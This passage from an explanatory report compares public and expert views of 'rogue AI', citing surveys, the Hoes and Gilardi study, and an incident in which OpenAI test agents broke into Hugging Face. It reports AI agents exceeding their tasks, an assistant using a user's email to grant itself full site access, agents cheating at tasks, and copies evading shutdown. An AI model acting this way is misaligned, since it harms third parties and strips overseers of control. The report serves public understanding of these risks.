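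The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel provides more recent human forecasts. Its founders set it up because little research had systematically mapped what experts and the public believed about AI (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). The panel also includes superforecasters, people who did unusually well in earlier forecasting contests. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes the round held from 19 May to 10 June 2026, before the July attack.

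The panel estimated the chance that AI would cause an event by 2050 that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. The median member of the public put it at 35 per cent, lower than the median expert's 62 per cent and the median superforecaster's 70 per cent. The forecasters most often expected such an event to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, neither of which has to involve an AI that escapes.

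Experts gave much lower probabilities for a catastrophe in which AI kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years:

| AI progress up to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks | 1% | 5% | 10% |

These figures also include catastrophes that people cause with AI, so the chance of a rogue AI causing one must be lower. Forecasters on both sides thought faster progress would raise the risk by leaving society less time to adapt. Some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective measures before so many people died.

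Experts and the public may be closer in their estimates than their answers suggest. Someone who sees a "moderate" chance of disaster might mean 5 per cent, the median researcher's answer in 2023. Politico's poll can't show whether this is so, because "moderate" doesn't correspond to a specific percentage.

### Whether extinction stories crowd out other worries

Critics often say that talk of extinction distracts people from harm AI is already doing. The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in a 2025 paper, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. In three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total, they showed people news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasised its benefits. They then compared how worried the groups were about different risks.

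In a study by Hoes and Gilardi, headlines about AI catastrophe made participants more worried about catastrophe but not less worried about present harms. Participants were much more concerned about immediate harms, such as bias, than about existential ones. The researchers registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to select a convenient result afterwards.

The result is good evidence that an individual can worry about both, but weaker evidence that newspapers and parliaments can give attention to both, because their space and time are limited. An editor who runs a story about extinction may drop one about biased software, even if readers would have cared about both.

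### Two pictures of a rogue AI

The public and experts share a central fear that people might be unable to stop an AI. About eight in ten American adults think it is extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, according to Ortutay and Sanders. Official definitions of loss of control describe the same problem.

The polls do not record what people imagine when they say this. A truck driver from Minnesota, interviewed for the same story, mentioned *The Terminator*, "where the robots came back and killed everybody", and said people relate to it. In that series, a military computer system becomes self-aware, treats people as a threat and turns the weapons it controls against them. Experts' scenarios differ from this in several ways.

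**Motive.** The film's machine wants people dead, whereas the agents in the real incidents were trying to complete tasks. Most researchers who fear an AI with a lasting aim don't think it would have to hate anyone. In *Rogue AI*, Furze gives a harmless example from his own home. He asked an AI assistant to upload drafts to his website, forgetting that it had no password for the site. The assistant used his email account to get in and gave itself a new login with full permissions. He had permitted every step but hadn't imagined the assistant would combine them this way. Some fictional machines also kill without malice. In *2001: A Space Odyssey*, the computer HAL kills astronauts who plan to disconnect it, partly because it thinks they would endanger its mission.

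Consciousness matters less than the films suggest. The neuroscientist Anil Seth, whom Furze quotes, objects to calling the OpenAI agents giddy or desperate because he says they feel nothing. Even if he is right, the break-in had the same effect on Hugging Face.

Films usually show a machine breaking free in a single moment, whereas researchers expect many attempts by many copies, most of which fail or do little. OpenAI's agents had been exchanging messages for two months before the attack. The danger might therefore build up through incidents that each seem too small to matter.

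People also tend to imagine an AI that controls everything connected to the internet. Experts worry about an AI that has to find chips, pay for or steal them, and keep replacing those it loses. An escaped AI with these limits could still do serious damage, but it could not control every device at once.

Finally, in some of the scenarios that worry researchers most, the AI stays inside a laboratory, company or government and uses access that people gave it. The public may already share part of this fear. In the October poll, 62 per cent of Americans saw a high risk that people would become unable to make decisions without AI's help, nearly twice as many as saw a high risk of extinction. That question was about dependence rather than a disloyal AI, but dependence is one reason people might hesitate to switch an AI off.

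### Why not unplug it?

Whether unplugging an AI would work depends on what it has done. If an agent has broken into somebody else's system, the agent's owner can stop it and the victim can cut off its access. The man whose assistant hacked a gym could have closed the program. But the damage may be done before anyone notices, and turning off the agent does not recover stolen data.

A developer can still shut down an agent that breaks out of its sandbox, but OpenAI's staff did not do so during the attack on Hugging Face because they did not know it was happening. Even someone who notices a problem needs the authority to stop the test, and must be willing to ruin an expensive one over what may be a false alarm.

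After a full escape, there would be no single place to shut the AI down. A hosting company could cut off a large model, and a model's owner could refuse to serve an agent that had copied only its own instructions, but each would first have to identify the model or agent. Small copies might run on thousands of devices without their owners' knowledge.

An AI working against its own organisation would run on machines the organisation could switch off, but staff might not know which copies to stop. OpenAI, for example, at first overlooked one version of its experimental model when it shut the others down. Stopping every AI in the building would be more reliable but might halt a hospital's bookings or a company's software. Goncalves De Oliviera's *What do the latest “rogue AI” security incidents mean for businesses?* suggests, as one precaution, arranging work so that another model can replace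 the first. The replacement might share the first model's faults, but having one would make it easier to decide to shut the first down.

### How experts divide by field

Experts disagree partly because they ask different questions. For *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*, Scientific American interviewed people from several fields about the hack. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor, said the agent had cheated at its task but had not gone rogue. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, thought "rogue" was fair if it meant that the agent went far beyond what OpenAI intended, without malicious goals of its own. Because both described an agent that overdid its task, much of their disagreement was about what "rogue" means.

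Stephen Casper, who teaches at Harvard's school of government, was surprised to learn that OpenAI had only just begun to monitor an agent's whole sequence of actions instead of judging each step separately. Joshua Saxe, who works in computer security, said that such tests had been normal for years, but that models had become powerful enough for mistakes in testing to reach real systems. Four people can't represent their fields, but their answers show why a security specialist might call an incident ordinary while a safety researcher calls it a warning, even when both have the facts right.

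Machine-learning researchers disagree more about the future. In April, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that most AI experts in universities and industry saw no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to humanity. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reported that by September, Anthropic researchers were publicly acknowledging a non-zero chance that AI would kill off humanity within a decade. One of them, Jacob Coxon, wrote that "No other human activity poses this level of danger."

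These statements conflict less than they seem to, because a 1 per cent chance over ten years is not zero, but few people would call it imminent. Experts may nevertheless have become more worried. The Star's *When AI goes rogue* (2026) says many people used to dismiss killer robots as hysteria or calculated hype, but more experts began giving serious warnings after the July attack. Ortutay likewise reports that researchers find it increasingly plausible that an AI could break away and follow its own agenda. Both are journalists' impressions, though, and no published survey appears to have repeated the 2023 question with a comparable group since the attack.

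Some of the disagreement comes from missing evidence, because sensible experts can make very different guesses about what is not yet known. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) described broad agreement that AI at the time lacked the abilities for a loss of control, but no consensus on how likely one was in future. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still listed a lack of detailed threat modelling among the gaps. It also found no reliable way to tell how abilities seen in tests would translate into danger later.

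Experts' views vary by employer as well as by field. In Pew's survey, 60 per cent of experts at universities had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39 per cent of experts at private companies. People in industry may know more about the safeguards, or they may be reluctant to think badly of their own work, but the survey results don't distinguish between these explanations.

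### Early warnings and overstated reports

People outside computer science have sometimes seen a danger before specialists encountered it. In his 1975 novel *The Shockwave Rider*, John Brunner imagined a self-copying program that nobody could kill while the network existed. The computer scientists Shoch and Hupp took the word "worm" from the "tapeworm" in his book. Brunner was right about the central problem, since they later lost control of a worm of their own, although theirs had an emergency stop.

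In February 2026, five months before the attack on Hugging Face, most Americans thought AI was moving too quickly. This is a weaker example, because a worry that general would have fitted almost any bad news about AI. It doesn't show that people had foreseen the attack.

News reports and popular accounts have also made events sound stranger than they were. In August 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote that three secret "AI civilizations" had risen and fallen inside OpenAI, and the opening post drew 685,000 views. Furze points out that these civilisations consisted of agents leaving files and folder names on a shared server. The real events were still alarming, but calling the agents a civilisation makes it harder to notice OpenAI's practical failure to stop them using the server.

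Reports about public fear can exaggerate too. Landymore's headline says most Americans are "terrified" of AI, but the poll measured how likely people thought a disaster was, and someone can think the risk is moderate without being terrified.

Dismissals can be just as wrong. Furze concludes that the systems "aren't going rogue" and are working exactly as designed, but OpenAI did not design its agents to attack a business partner. He is right that careless security gave the systems their opportunity. However, he relies on Anthropic's first explanation, which blamed the set-up more than the models, and the company later withdrew that judgement.

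### Questions to ask about the next rogue AI story

A reader without technical training can learn a lot from a new report by looking for the answers to a few questions:

1. Did a person direct the attack? Furze mentions a swarm of agents that took more than 2,500 personnel records from a government. Someone had assembled it from freely available software, so it may have been misuse, however little help the agents needed afterwards.
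2. What was the AI's task, and what had its operators ruled out? An agent that cheats to finish a job is a different problem from one that pursues the same unwanted aim in job after job.
3. Did it defeat a barrier, or had somebody left the way open? Both matter, but only the first shows that the AI could get past a defence.
4. Where was the model running? If it stayed on its developer's machines, it had not fully escaped, even if it reached computers on another continent.
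5. Did it copy its weights, its instructions or just a small program? Headlines may call any of these "self-replication", and they differ greatly in what the copy can do alone.
6. Was this a real event, a test or a forecast? In a test, look for what the researchers made easier, such as planted weaknesses or missing defenders.
7. How many attempts were there? One break-in in ten runs and one in 100,000 can produce the same headline.
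8. Who noticed, and how long did it take? A long delay is worrying even when the damage was small, because a more harmful agent would have had the same time.
9. Who has checked the account, and what do they stand to gain? Goncalves De Oliviera points out that disclosures can make a developer look responsible and may also encourage rules that smaller competitors struggle to meet. An account from the victim or an outside investigator helps, especially if they saw the original records.
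10. What harm actually happened, and what would have had to go differently for it to be worse? If the answer is one more careless setting, the story deserves more attention than if it would have taken a new kind of AI.
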